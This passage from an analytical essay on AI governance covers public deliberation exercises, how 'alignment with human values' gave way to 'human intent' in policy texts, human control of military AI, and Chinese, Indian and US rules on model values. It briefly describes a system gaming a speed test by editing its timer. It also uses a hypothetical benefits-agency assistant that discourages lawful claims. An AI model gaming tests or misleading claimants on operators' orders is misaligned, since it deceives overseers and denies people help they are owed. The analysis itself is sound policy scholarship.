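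Taiwan's digital ministry also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, and its alignment assemblies involved more discussion. For the largest, in March 2024, the ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered. They met online for a day, in groups of about ten, to discuss how platforms should deal with fraud and false information, including by using AI. Large majorities supported stricter checks on advertisers. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement. The assembly probably helped, but advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements had already caused a scandal, so a similar law might have passed without it.

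The assembly's work could feed into law, unlike that of Anthropic's participants, but it dealt with rules for companies rather than the values of a model. In a Taiwanese government transcript published by PDIS, one speaker links the two projects and claims Anthropic showed that its researchers' constitution "pales in comparison" with the public's. This overstates the result, which was that the public's constitution led to less bias and equal performance.

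More recent exercises have mostly produced advice. *Citizen's Assembly on AI* (EPFL AI Center, 2025) describes how 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland deliberated for four days in November 2025, after a survey of 734 people. Two universities and a specialist organisation ran the assembly. The participants' 20 proposals include a federal AI office, long-term research funding, and labels for human-created work, but no Swiss authority has to adopt them.

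Companies have continued to ask the public for opinions. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64 per cent feared that AI would cause job losses, but developers cannot tell from a list of fears how a chatbot should behave. *Can AI See Me?* (RadicalxChange, 2026) reports that only 39 people joined an online side event of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. They considered 84 statements, from which the organisers drew ten principles. Governments at the Dialogue were not obliged to consider these principles.

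### Legitimacy and the final say

Dilhac gave the Canadian committee three reasons for involving citizens. First, AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say. Second, its ethical dilemmas involve many values, and in a diverse society experts can clarify these dilemmas but should not settle them alone. Third, people will not trust AI unless they have taken part in the conversation about it. The first two reasons support Gabriel's point about endorsement. The third is weaker, because an organisation can win people's trust without deserving it, and a well-publicised workshop may be an easy way to do so.

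Whether an exercise makes a rule more legitimate depends a good deal on who took part. In the UNESCO workshops, 49 per cent of participants were women, and 41 per cent of those who answered a survey afterwards said they belonged to a marginalised group. But 73 per cent had a university degree, 65 per cent were aged 18 to 34, and people without an internet connection could not join. Noiseau and colleagues reply that they wanted a range of arguments, not a representative sample of the world's population. This is a good defence of the workshops as a source of ideas, but it does not allow UNESCO to say that the world's public endorsed the result.

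Random selection, as in Taiwan and Switzerland, solves much of this problem, though people who dislike meetings or cannot get time off will still decline. Organizers must still decide which population to select from. Anthropic's sample represented American adults, but people all over the world use its models.

Indigenous participants in the UNESCO process called their inclusion tokenistic, because UNESCO had brought them in near the end, when the agenda was fixed and, as some of them saw it, the results were too. Noiseau and colleagues largely accept this criticism, and know of no earlier consultation specifically with Indigenous peoples. They also describe a French consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant insisted that the technology served only private interests and refused to listen to opposing arguments. The organisers eventually excluded him and blamed faulty recruitment.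 Such exclusions can remove outright opposition to a technology from the record and make agreement look broader than it is. The organisers of the UNESCO workshops tried to prevent this by asking facilitators to report positions that the group could not reconcile, and by holding separate sessions for women and for Indigenous people.

In none of the main exercises did the participants have the final say.

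| Exercise | People | Highest form reached | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | Over 500 in person | Deliberation | The university's working group |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2020 | Over 800 responses online, over 500 people at regional meetings, 611 in workshops | Deliberation, for 287 of them | Member states |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2018–19 | Over 500 commenters | Consultation | The 52 experts |
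| EU guidance on the AI Act | About 383 respondents | Consultation | European Commission |
| Public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | Votes that shaped an experimental model | Anthropic |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | About 450 | Deliberation | Ministry and legislature |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Deliberation | Swiss authorities |

Consulting the public without being bound by the result is easier to defend for governments than for companies. In a democracy, at least, voters can remove a government that ignores a good proposal. Nobody elected the 611 people in UNESCO's workshops, so it would have been strange to let them overrule 193 states. Companies don't answer to voters. Their customers can leave, but people affected by their models without choosing to be, such as a tenant whose claim an assistant reads, cannot. The case for letting the public decide is therefore strongest where a private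 developer sets the values of a widely used model, and in 2023 Anthropic let the public decide only in part.

Organisers have good reasons not to hand every decision to the public. A majority may vote to treat a minority badly, so any public vote needs human rights as a minimum standard. People may also choose rules that a developer cannot make a model follow. But organisers do not need complete discretion to deal with either problem. The benefits agency could promise in advance to adopt whatever order a randomly selected panel recommends, as long as it is lawful and does not discriminate against anyone, and to publish its reasons if it refuses. The minister would give up very little, since all three groups put the adviser's rule last.

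## Alignment with human values and alignment with human intent

Suppose the benefits agency lets a panel of claimants choose the order of its queue. The agency must then get its AI assistant to follow that order, which is an alignment problem. The word "alignment" has appeared in AI policy texts since at least 2017. The early texts mostly concerned alignment with human values. From 2023, governments worried about the most capable AI systems began to write about alignment with human intent, which is a narrower target.

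### Asilomar, January 2017

The best-known early wording came from a conference of researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports into a list of principles, revised it after surveying the attendees, and had small groups rework it at the meeting. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants.

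Under principle 10, headed "Value Alignment", designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour "align with human values throughout their operation". Unlike most of the policy texts, this sets a standard for the system itself. Principle 11 gives some idea of the values, since it calls for AI compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. The participants knew that the choice of values was still unsettled, and principle 2 includes "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions that deserve research funding. This is the same question as the normative problem in Gabriel's article, which appeared three years later.

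Some signatories disliked the wording of the tenth principle. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) interviewed several of them. Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" might be too strong, because perfect alignment may be impossible. Toby Walsh wanted to remove "highly" so that the principle would also cover simple autonomous systems. Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that humanity does not agree on its values, and that even the shared ones change.

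Stuart Russell, who helped to pioneer the idea of value alignment, explained it to Conn with the story of King Midas, which Gabriel later used to show the danger of obeying instructions literally. The story is an odd illustration of a principle about values, because a power that understood what Midas meant would have made him rich without turning his food to gold, and whether he was right to want so much money would still be an open question. People were already confusing values with intent in 2017.

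California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, a few weeks before the OECD's expert group first met. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, reprints all 23.

### "Values-alignment" at the OECD

In its online rationale for principle 1.2, on human-centred values, the OECD calls for "values-alignment" in AI systems, which can help ensure that their behaviours protect human rights and "align with human-centred values throughout their operation". Asilomar principle 10 contains the same phrase without "-centred".

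The OECD's change of phrase makes it less likely that two writers arrived at the closing words separately, though the words are ordinary enough for that to be possible. Principle 1.2 itself uses the OECD's usual phrase for the whole life of a system, "throughout the AI system lifecycle", but the explanation uses the phrase in the Asilomar text instead. Both passages also refer to the systems' behaviour, and "ensure" in one corresponds to "assured" in the other.

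The OECD, however, left out the systems' goals and did not limit the passage to highly autonomous systems. It also wrote that alignment "can help ensure" good behaviour, a weaker claim than the one Bengio had found too strong. These changes would suit an organisation writing about ordinary products such as credit-scoring software, so they are not evidence that anyone at the OECD had read the interviews.

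The explanation is undated, but it accompanies the 2019 wording of principle 1.2, without the additions on misinformation and misuse that the OECD made in May 2024. In the *Overview and agenda* for an experts' meeting on 26 and 27 February 2020, the OECD mentioned the "recent launch" of the website. The passage therefore probably went online between early 2020 and May 2024, though the draft may be older. Either way, the Asilomar wording came first. The explanation is not part of the Recommendation that ministers adopted, so no government has committed itself to "values-alignment" by adhering to the OECD's principles.

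Another possible source is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from the IEEE, the engineers' association that had a member in the OECD's expert group. The IEEE released a first version in December 2016, a few weeks before the Asilomar conference, and a finished edition in March 2019. One chapter proposed building values into machines in three steps: identify the norms of the community that a system will affect, build those norms into the system, and evaluate whether the system's norms match the community's. For example, a robot in a nursing home would have to learn whether residents expect a knock before anyone enters.

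The IEEE's method fits the OECD's idea that alignment is a matter of careful design. It fits less well with a single set of human-centred values for everyone, because the norms would differ from one nursing home to the next. The same people might also have influenced the IEEE's method, since the co-chairs of its committee on the safety of very advanced AI came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, and the Future of Life Institute.

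The OECD probably took its closing words from Asilomar, either directly or through another document that repeated them. The words could have reached the OECD in several ways, including through the Japanese guidelines that drew on the Future of Life Institute's principles or through the expert group's members from OpenAI and DeepMind. This is not proven, because the OECD mentions the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the passage but gives no source for "values-alignment".

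The case that the OECD borrowed the idea as well as the words is much weaker. The OECD explains values-alignment as the systems' "design with appropriate safeguards", including a capacity for human intervention and oversight. This is mostly about what people can do when a system goes wrong, whereas alignment at Asilomar was about what a system pursues. The OECD also recommends human-rights impact assessments, codes of conduct and quality labels.

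The benefits agency could easily satisfy the gloss, because its officials can read every answer the assistant gives and switch it off whenever they like. They leave it running because they want to discourage claims, and it does. The OECD's next sentence requires behaviour that protects and promotes human rights, and the agency would still fail that requirement if those rights include social security. The safeguards were supposed to produce that behaviour, but they do so only if the people in charge of them want it.

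### From values to intent

Governments were slow to take up alignment researchers' main worry, that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody had chosen for it. The EU's expert group mentioned it in a footnote in 2018, but described it as a loss of alignment with "human values". In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the UK government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". This was an unusual admission for a government at the time, but the phrase leaves open whether the system would be non-aligned with instructions, intentions or values.

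Two years later the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable AI could create substantial risks through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Human intent" here means what Gabriel calls expressed intentions, though the governments did not specify whose.

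The Bletchley Declaration also covers values, but in other paragraphs, and does not connect them with alignment. The governments wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and listed human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy among the matters to address. In a comment on the declaration, CSER, the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, welcomed the mention of rights and fairness but warned that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

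The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* supports this. In it, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI called for aligning AI with human values. In the same short statement, he also worried about systems that act against their users' interests and systems that "don't do what we want them to do". He named three of Gabriel's six targets, or something close to them, as if they were one.

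The word "intent" most likely came from AI developers and researchers. In 2018 the computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. In July 2023, four months before the summit, OpenAI announced a research programme on how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. By September, Christiano was on the advisory board of the UK government's taskforce on frontier AI. He could have influenced the declaration from that position, but this does not show that he suggested the phrase.

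The EU then copied the Bletchley Declaration's fourteen-word phrase about misuse and control exactly. The phrase appears in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). This is a far clearer case of borrowing than the OECD's, because the run of identical words is twice as long and the recital acknowledges that the concern came from elsewhere, attributing it to "international approaches".

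Later policy texts continued to refer to values as well as intent. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the summit and Bengio chaired, first appeared in full in January 2025. It defines alignment by "human intentions or values", and explains that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The second edition, published in February 2026, uses a similarly broad definition. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate model tendencies that can lead to systemic risk, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second.

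| Date | Text | Wording | Target implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar principle 10 | "human values" | Values, with the choice left open |
| Probably 2020–24 | OECD's explanation of principle 1.2 | "human-centred values" | Values, mainly human rights |
| September 2021 | UK National AI Strategy | "non-aligned" | None stated |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "human intent" | Intentions, of nobody in particular |
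| June 2024 | AI Act, recital 110 | "human intent" | The same |
| January 2025 and February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report* | "human intentions or values" (2025) | Either, for anyone from a developer to a whole society |
| July 2025 | Code of Practice | "human intent"; "human values" | Both, as separate items |

The Code of Practice is the most careful of these texts, because a developer who follows it has to consider that a model might do exactly what someone intended and still violate people's rights. But it covers only large-scale risks from the most capable models, so a benefits office that misleads its own claimants would probably fall outside it.

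### Why governments wrote "intent"

Alignment with intent is easier to test than alignment with values. Suppose a safety team asks an AI system to make a slow program run faster, and the system edits the timer to report a shorter time. The team can say at once that this is not what they meant. To test whether the system had good values, they would first have to agree on the right answers to moral questions, such as whether an assistant should help a daughter refuse the husband her father has chosen.

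The advantage is real but smaller than it looks, partly because Christiano's definition concerns what a system is *trying* to do, and a test shows only what it does. A system may fail the speed task because it misunderstood the request, or pass because it recognised the test. People's intentions can also be incomplete. Someone who asks for a faster program may never have considered whether they would accept it using twice as much memory, in which case they had no intention about memory for testers to check.

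Alignment with human intent is also more neutral between moral views, which helps when many governments have to agree. China, Saudi Arabia, Ireland and the United States all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They would have struggled to agree on whether an AI system should mock a religion or criticise a head of state, but all four would object to a system that ignored its operators and copied itself onto other computers.

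A third reason is that almost every other target depends on alignment with intent. A government that wants its benefits assistant to respect the right to social security needs engineers who can make the assistant do what they intend. If they can't, the choice of values hardly matters. This is why Gabriel, who rejects intentions as the final target, still approves of research on following them.

### The agency gets what it intended

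A system can score well on this standard and still do wrong, as the agency's assistant does. The agency's officials intend to reduce claims, including lawful ones. Suppose that 1,000 tenants who qualify for housing support ask the assistant about it in a year, and 200 of them give up after it dwells on the penalties for false claims. A tester who measured alignment with the officials' intent would count those 200 as successes and rate the assistant above an honest one. The rating would be higher still if the assistant put off 300.

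The officials still control the assistant, which conceals nothing from them and would stop if they told it to. But 200 households have not received help they are legally entitled to.

The phrase "human intent" also leaves open whether the assistant should follow the officials or the tenants, who are human too and intend to find out whether they should apply. If the assistant followed the tenants' intentions, these 1,000 tenants would do much better, but it would also help someone who meant to claim for a flat they had never lived in. Choosing between people therefore requires a rule from somewhere else, such as a view about what officials and claimants owe each other. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues' objection to disproportionate favour provides part of that rule.

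A defender of the Bletchley wording could reasonably reply that the governments named two sources of risk, and that the agency's conduct belongs under the first, intentional misuse. On this view, researchers should make AI do what people intend and leave the law to deal with those who intend harm. Societies treat most tools this way, and don't expect a telephone, for example, to block a fraudster's call.

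The answer works only if people can agree on what counts as misuse, which requires a judgement about values. The officials would say they were using the assistant properly, to protect public money. Ministers who have a chatbot withhold news of a protest see this as keeping public order, though their critics see it as misuse. The Bletchley signatories avoided an argument about values under the heading of "alignment", but they will face the same argument whenever they have to decide whether something is misuse.

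The comparison with a telephone also has limits, because a telephone does not compose the misleading message. If the agency had relied on human staff, some might have refused to discourage lawful claims, or told a journalist. An assistant perfectly aligned with the officials' intent would do neither, which would remove an obstacle for the officials. The law could replace some of that resistance with independent checks, perhaps by the Framework Convention's oversight bodies, but only after somebody noticed that claims had fallen.

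### The World Economic Forum's value alignment

Some groups outside government still define alignment in terms of human values. *AI Value Alignment* (2024), from a council of experts convened by the World Economic Forum, defines value alignment as keeping the behaviour, decisions and outcomes of AI systems in harmony with human values, ethical principles, social norms and fundamental rights. The council's co-chair, Virginia Dignum, wrote the foreword. She had earlier been a member of the EU's expert group, and reportedly threatened to leave it if the section on long-term risks stayed in the group's text.

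Dignum may not have changed her mind. The World Economic Forum borrows the alignment researchers' term and some of their techniques, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from what they do. But it describes value alignment as "fundamentally about human accountability", even if systems become more intelligent than people and control becomes an issue. Most of its advice is familiar from applied ethics: consulting the people affected, testing for bias, documenting decisions, and having independent auditors check the results.

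The Forum's method is more specific than the OECD's explanation. Designers turn a value into a norm and the norm into a requirement, then check whether the system meets that requirement. In one of the Forum's examples, a hospital starts with the value of patient autonomy. The norm is to respect patients' choices about treatment. The requirement is a decision-support tool that takes in those choices and gives patients the information they need. A survey of patients afterwards shows whether it worked.

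The benefits agency could use the same steps. It could start with the value of honest administration and derive the norm that the assistant tells people what they are entitled to. The requirement might be that the assistant mentions every benefit for which an enquirer seems to qualify. Auditors could then pose as tenants and count how often the assistant left one out. This would expose the problem that a test of the officials' intent had missed. The officials would have no reason to start the exercise, though, so somebody above them would have to order it.

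The method is less helpful when people disagree about the value itself. The Forum observes that patients decide alone in some cultures and with their families in others, and it recommends letting relatives contribute "where appropriate". This advice would not have helped the 85-year-old widow whose children wanted a camera in her bedroom, because both sides could have claimed that their reading of autonomy was the appropriate one.

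The Forum's list of sources of values runs from international instruments through moral philosophy, national law and social norms to people's preferences about a particular product. The Forum says social norms must give way to universal human values and to the law, but it has no similar rule for a conflict between the law and human rights. One of its examples of national law is Thailand's ban on insulting the monarch, which it says an AI system there must obey. UN human-rights experts have repeatedly called on Thailand to repeal that law because it punishes legitimate speech. If a Thai student asks an assistant for an essay on the arguments against monarchy, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports writing it and the criminal law may forbid it. The assistant would be aligned with a source on the Forum's list whether it wrote the essay or refused.

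Governments at Bletchley could avoid this conflict by writing "intent". The Forum chose "values", so it had to face the conflict, and it did not resolve it. It proposes red lines that apply everywhere, such as a ban on discriminatory practices. These resemble human rights as a minimum standard, but they would help the student only if they included freedom of expression.

### "Human control" in Washington and Shenzhen

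In 2026 the American and Chinese governments discussed AI in terms of human control, which requires agreement on even less. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at the White House on 24 September, while President Trump resisted curbs. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the visit produced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It mentions neither values nor intent.

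The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own proposal and records no answer from Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

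A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced something more specific. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he gave a much narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks out one truck to attack is making a military decision, but few generals would call the attack a major operation.

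Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule would work. In a narrower precedent from November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Control differs from alignment with either values or intent. People control a system if they can direct, correct and stop it. A badly aligned system can be under control if a commander catches its mistakes in time. A system can also do what its commander meant even if nobody could have stopped it from doing something else. Control is valuable largely because people may be wrong about whether a system is aligned, and they then need a way to correct the problem.

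A requirement for human control does not specify what a commander should order. A general who uses an AI system to plan an attack on a hospital full of patients is in control throughout, but the Geneva Conventions forbid the attack, with or without AI. The United States and China can both endorse human control without agreeing on what the humans should do with it or which humans should have it.

Having a human "involved", as Bessent puts it, may not even guarantee control. In the benefits agency, an official signs every refusal of housing support and nearly always does what the assistant recommends. An officer with twenty seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is involved in much the same way. For the officer's approval to provide more control, the two governments would have to agree on details such as how much time the officer has, what information comes with each target, and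 whether the officer is penalized for refusing one.

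## National values in AI strategies and rules for models

Even when humans control AI, each government still has to decide what they should use it for. Most governments have set out some values in a national AI strategy, and these strategies are very similar. China and the United States have also made rules about what AI models may tell people. These rules come closer than other policy texts to setting an alignment target by law.

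### Forty-one similar strategies

In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy. By January 2024, according to the OECD's report to ministers, 41 of the 46 countries adhering to its Recommendation had one, and three more were preparing one. Most of these strategies covered inclusive growth, sustainable development, well-being, human-centred values and fairness, the subjects of the OECD's first two principles.

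This may show less influence than it seems to. The OECD compared the strategies by sorting their contents under its own principles, and "human-centred values and fairness" is broad enough to cover almost anything a government might say about ethics. It also relies on its twice-yearly survey of governments, and officials who answer it have a reason to describe their programmes in OECD terms. France's "IA Booster", which helps small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, appears in the report as an initiative for inclusive growth.

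Canada and Japan published AI strategies in 2017, and France and Germany in 2018, so none of them can have copied the principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019. National delegations supplied most of the OECD's expert group, so the OECD may have borrowed some ideas from national strategies. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye reported that their later strategies draw on the OECD's principles. Most other later strategies contain values that governments with similar constitutions and human-rights treaties would be expected to include with or without the OECD's principles. The OECD's influence is much easier to see in its definition of an AI system, which the EU adopted for the AI Act and the Council of Europe adopted for its treaty.

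### Constitutional morality in India

India is not an OECD member, but as a G20 government it supported the G20's AI principles, which are nearly identical to the OECD's. Its own first attempt at AI ethics starts from the Indian constitution. *Responsible AI* (2021), published by the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, appeals to "constitutional morality", the idea that the constitution's values take priority over what most people approve of. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, told the Constituent Assembly in 1948 that constitutional morality was not a natural sentiment and that Indians would have to cultivate it.

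The paper cites two court cases about gay sex, Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar, and attributes both to the Supreme Court. But the Delhi High Court decided Naz Foundation in 2009, and the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2013. The Supreme Court reversed its position in Navtej Johar in 2018, relying on constitutional morality to decriminalise gay sex despite considerable public disapproval.

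Constitutional morality is a fairly distinctive answer to the question of whose values AI should follow. It depends on the commitments India made in 1950, as judges interpret them, whereas an overlapping consensus depends on what people with different outlooks can accept now. It therefore protects minorities even where no consensus exists.

Suppose a woman asks a government advice chatbot how she can marry a man from another caste against both families' wishes. If the chatbot followed constitutional morality, it would tell her about the Special Marriage Act, which lets couples marry across caste and religion, and about the police protection that the Supreme Court ordered for threatened couples in 2018. But the last of NITI Aayog's seven principles says that AI should "not disturb in any way social harmony in community relationships". A cautious developer could take that as a reason to refer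 her to a family counsellor. The paper does not say how to resolve such a conflict, though its account of constitutional morality clearly favours telling her about her rights.

The other six principles are safety, equality, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and accountability, which could appear on almost any international list. NITI Aayog reviewed the EU expert group's guidelines and texts from Singapore and the United States, and the World Economic Forum was its "knowledge partner". The constitution adds to the meaning of these principles. Article 15 forbids discrimination but allows special provision for disadvantaged castes and tribes. A developer who equated fairness with ignoring group membership would therefore build a college admissions system that could not apply the reserved places Indian law allows.

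Mohandas, Basu and Tandon responded to the 2020 draft in *Comments on the Working Document*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. They called the draft a significant statement of intent because it accepted that responsible AI must fulfil constitutional responsibilities.

India's more recent text puts less weight on this. A committee set up by the electronics ministry wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which contain seven "sutras" adapted from a Reserve Bank committee's report on AI in finance. None of the sutras mentions constitutional morality. One is "Innovation over Restraint". Under another, "People First", AI systems should "reflect the value systems of the people" they serve. The government's Press Information Bureau shortens this phrase to "reflect societal values" in its summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

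Taken literally, that reverses the 2021 ranking, because constitutional morality is supposed to override societal values. Many people in the young woman's town may think she should obey her parents. The committee probably did not intend this. It thinks existing law can handle most of AI's risks, and for biased hiring software it lists statutes that protect disabled people, transgender people, and disadvantaged castes and tribes. Still, a developer who worked only from the sutras would have less reason to help the young woman than one who had read the older paper, though neither text is legally binding.

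### From human values to socialist values in China

China's first AI principles were also general. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) reports that a government committee created in February 2019 issued them on 17 June, less than four weeks after the OECD adopted its own. The list begins with harmony and human-friendliness, followed by fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, and respect for privacy. In an English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), the preamble refers to the UN's sustainable development goals and to "a human community with a shared future", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy.

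The same committee published more detailed ethical norms in September 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises them as calling for people to follow "the common values of mankind" and respect human rights. They also mention national and regional ethics, with no guidance on what to do if these differ from the common values. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the norms cover the management, research, supply and use of AI. They include a warning against both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks.

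Both texts are soft law and put duties on people. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are binding and deal much more directly with what a model produces. Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued them, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values".

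The Communist Party announced twelve such values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The measures do not list these values, but Article 4 lists forbidden content, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything that harms the nation's image. A model therefore upholds the values mainly by avoiding such content. A draft from April 2023 said that generated content should "reflect" the values, which sounds more like a demand for positive statements.

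Many of the other provisions resemble EU rules, including those against discrimination and for privacy. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a university that builds a model for its own research is exempt. They cite Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as their sources.

### How China tests a model

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purpose is to support registration and testing. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to breaches of trade secrets, and describes three tests of a model's answers.

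| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 per cent mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any other processing. A company therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers and cannot rely on a keyword filter to meet the mark. The standard recommends fine-tuning the model on examples that people have labelled for safety. This is alignment in the technical sense, with a target that the state has chosen. The standard also asks providers to make answers respond better to "the intent of users' input", so the model is supposed to follow users' intentions within the limits set by the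 state's values.

The first test is lenient enough that a model could fail about half the questions on socialist values and still pass. Eight of the risks come under those values, and each needs at least 50 questions, which makes 400 out of 2,000. If a bank had exactly that mix, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. The model may fail 100 questions in total, so it could fail 100 of those 200 if it got everything else right. It would probably then fail the second test, which concentrates on socialist values and discrimination.

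The third test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, so it cannot pass by refusing all sensitive questions.

The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a police research institute. The providers also build the question banks, although the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models.

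### "Truth-seeking" in American purchasing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model not to slant its answers towards an ideology. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into the model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

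The order's one example of such an ideology is "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which it describes at length. The complaint has some basis, since an image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. But the description of DEI also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists regard as subjects for research.

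The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 that requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, user instructions, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as bias test results. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance has no question bank or pass mark. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the contract may have to pay for removing its model.

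The administration has since tried to extend the policy. Another executive order, signed the same day as the guidance, asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, proposed a contract clause containing the two principles. The first draft also barred models from refusing work because of their vendors' own policies. That would go well beyond neutrality, because an agency's instructions would override the developer's values as well as its politics.

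The July order builds on a December 2020 order from Trump's first term on trustworthy AI in government. It cites no work on alignment, although its rule about which judgements a developer may build into a model is plainly about alignment.

### One question about the Korean War

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant who started the Korean War and whether China was right to join it. There is strong evidence that North Korea started the war by invading the South on 25 June 1950, and Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that Stalin had approved the plan and Mao had consented to it. Whether China was right to join is disputed. It sent troops that October as American-led UN forces approached its border, and historians disagree about how much Mao was defending China and how much he was pursuing revolution.

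An assistant that serves the public in China should answer, because the standard discourages refusing questions about history. But its answer must not harm the nation's image or insult the soldiers who died. Anyone who publishes such insults in China risks prosecution. In 2022 a Chinese court sentenced the former journalist Luo Changping to seven months in prison for a post that mocked Chinese soldiers who had frozen to death in the Korean War.

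The Chinese rules leave open whether the assistant may say that North Korea invaded the South, or that Mao had agreed to the invasion beforehand. The standard judges accuracy partly by "mainstream perception" but does not define whose perception counts. A cautious developer would probably follow Xi's speech of October 2020, in which he said that a civil war "broke out" and the United States then intervened. Both statements are defensible, but a user who read only those would not learn who attacked first.

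If an official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs preparing an exhibition asked the department's assistant the same question, truth-seeking would require it to say that North Korea invaded and that the evidence about Mao's motives is mixed. Neutrality should stop it from pushing a view on whether China was right. On this question the American rule gives the better result, and most historians could accept the answer.

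The rule is less clear if the official then asks why the 24th Infantry, a segregated Black regiment, did badly in some early battles. The US Army's own history, *Black Soldier, White Army* (1996), puts much of the blame on segregation and racial prejudice. A truthful assistant should report that finding, but an explanation that relies on systemic racism is close to what the order calls DEI. The order leaves agencies and vendors to resolve this conflict, and a vendor with a large contract at stake may prefer a vaguer answer.

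An assistant would learn little about Korea from either Indian text. The principle of social harmony would matter more if someone asked who attacked whom in a particular town during the 1947 partition of India. An assistant could avoid disturbing relations between Hindus and Muslims by saying little, but families on either side might reasonably want to know what happened.

| Text | Sources it names | Applies to |
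|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog, 2021 | Constitution, court rulings, foreign guidelines | Anyone in India, as advice |
| *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025 | Reserve Bank committee's report, existing laws | Industry and regulators, as advice |
| Chinese principles, 2019 | UN development goals, "shared future" | Everyone involved in AI, as soft law |
| Chinese norms, 2021 | China's 2017 AI plan, the 2019 principles | Everyone involved in AI, as soft law |
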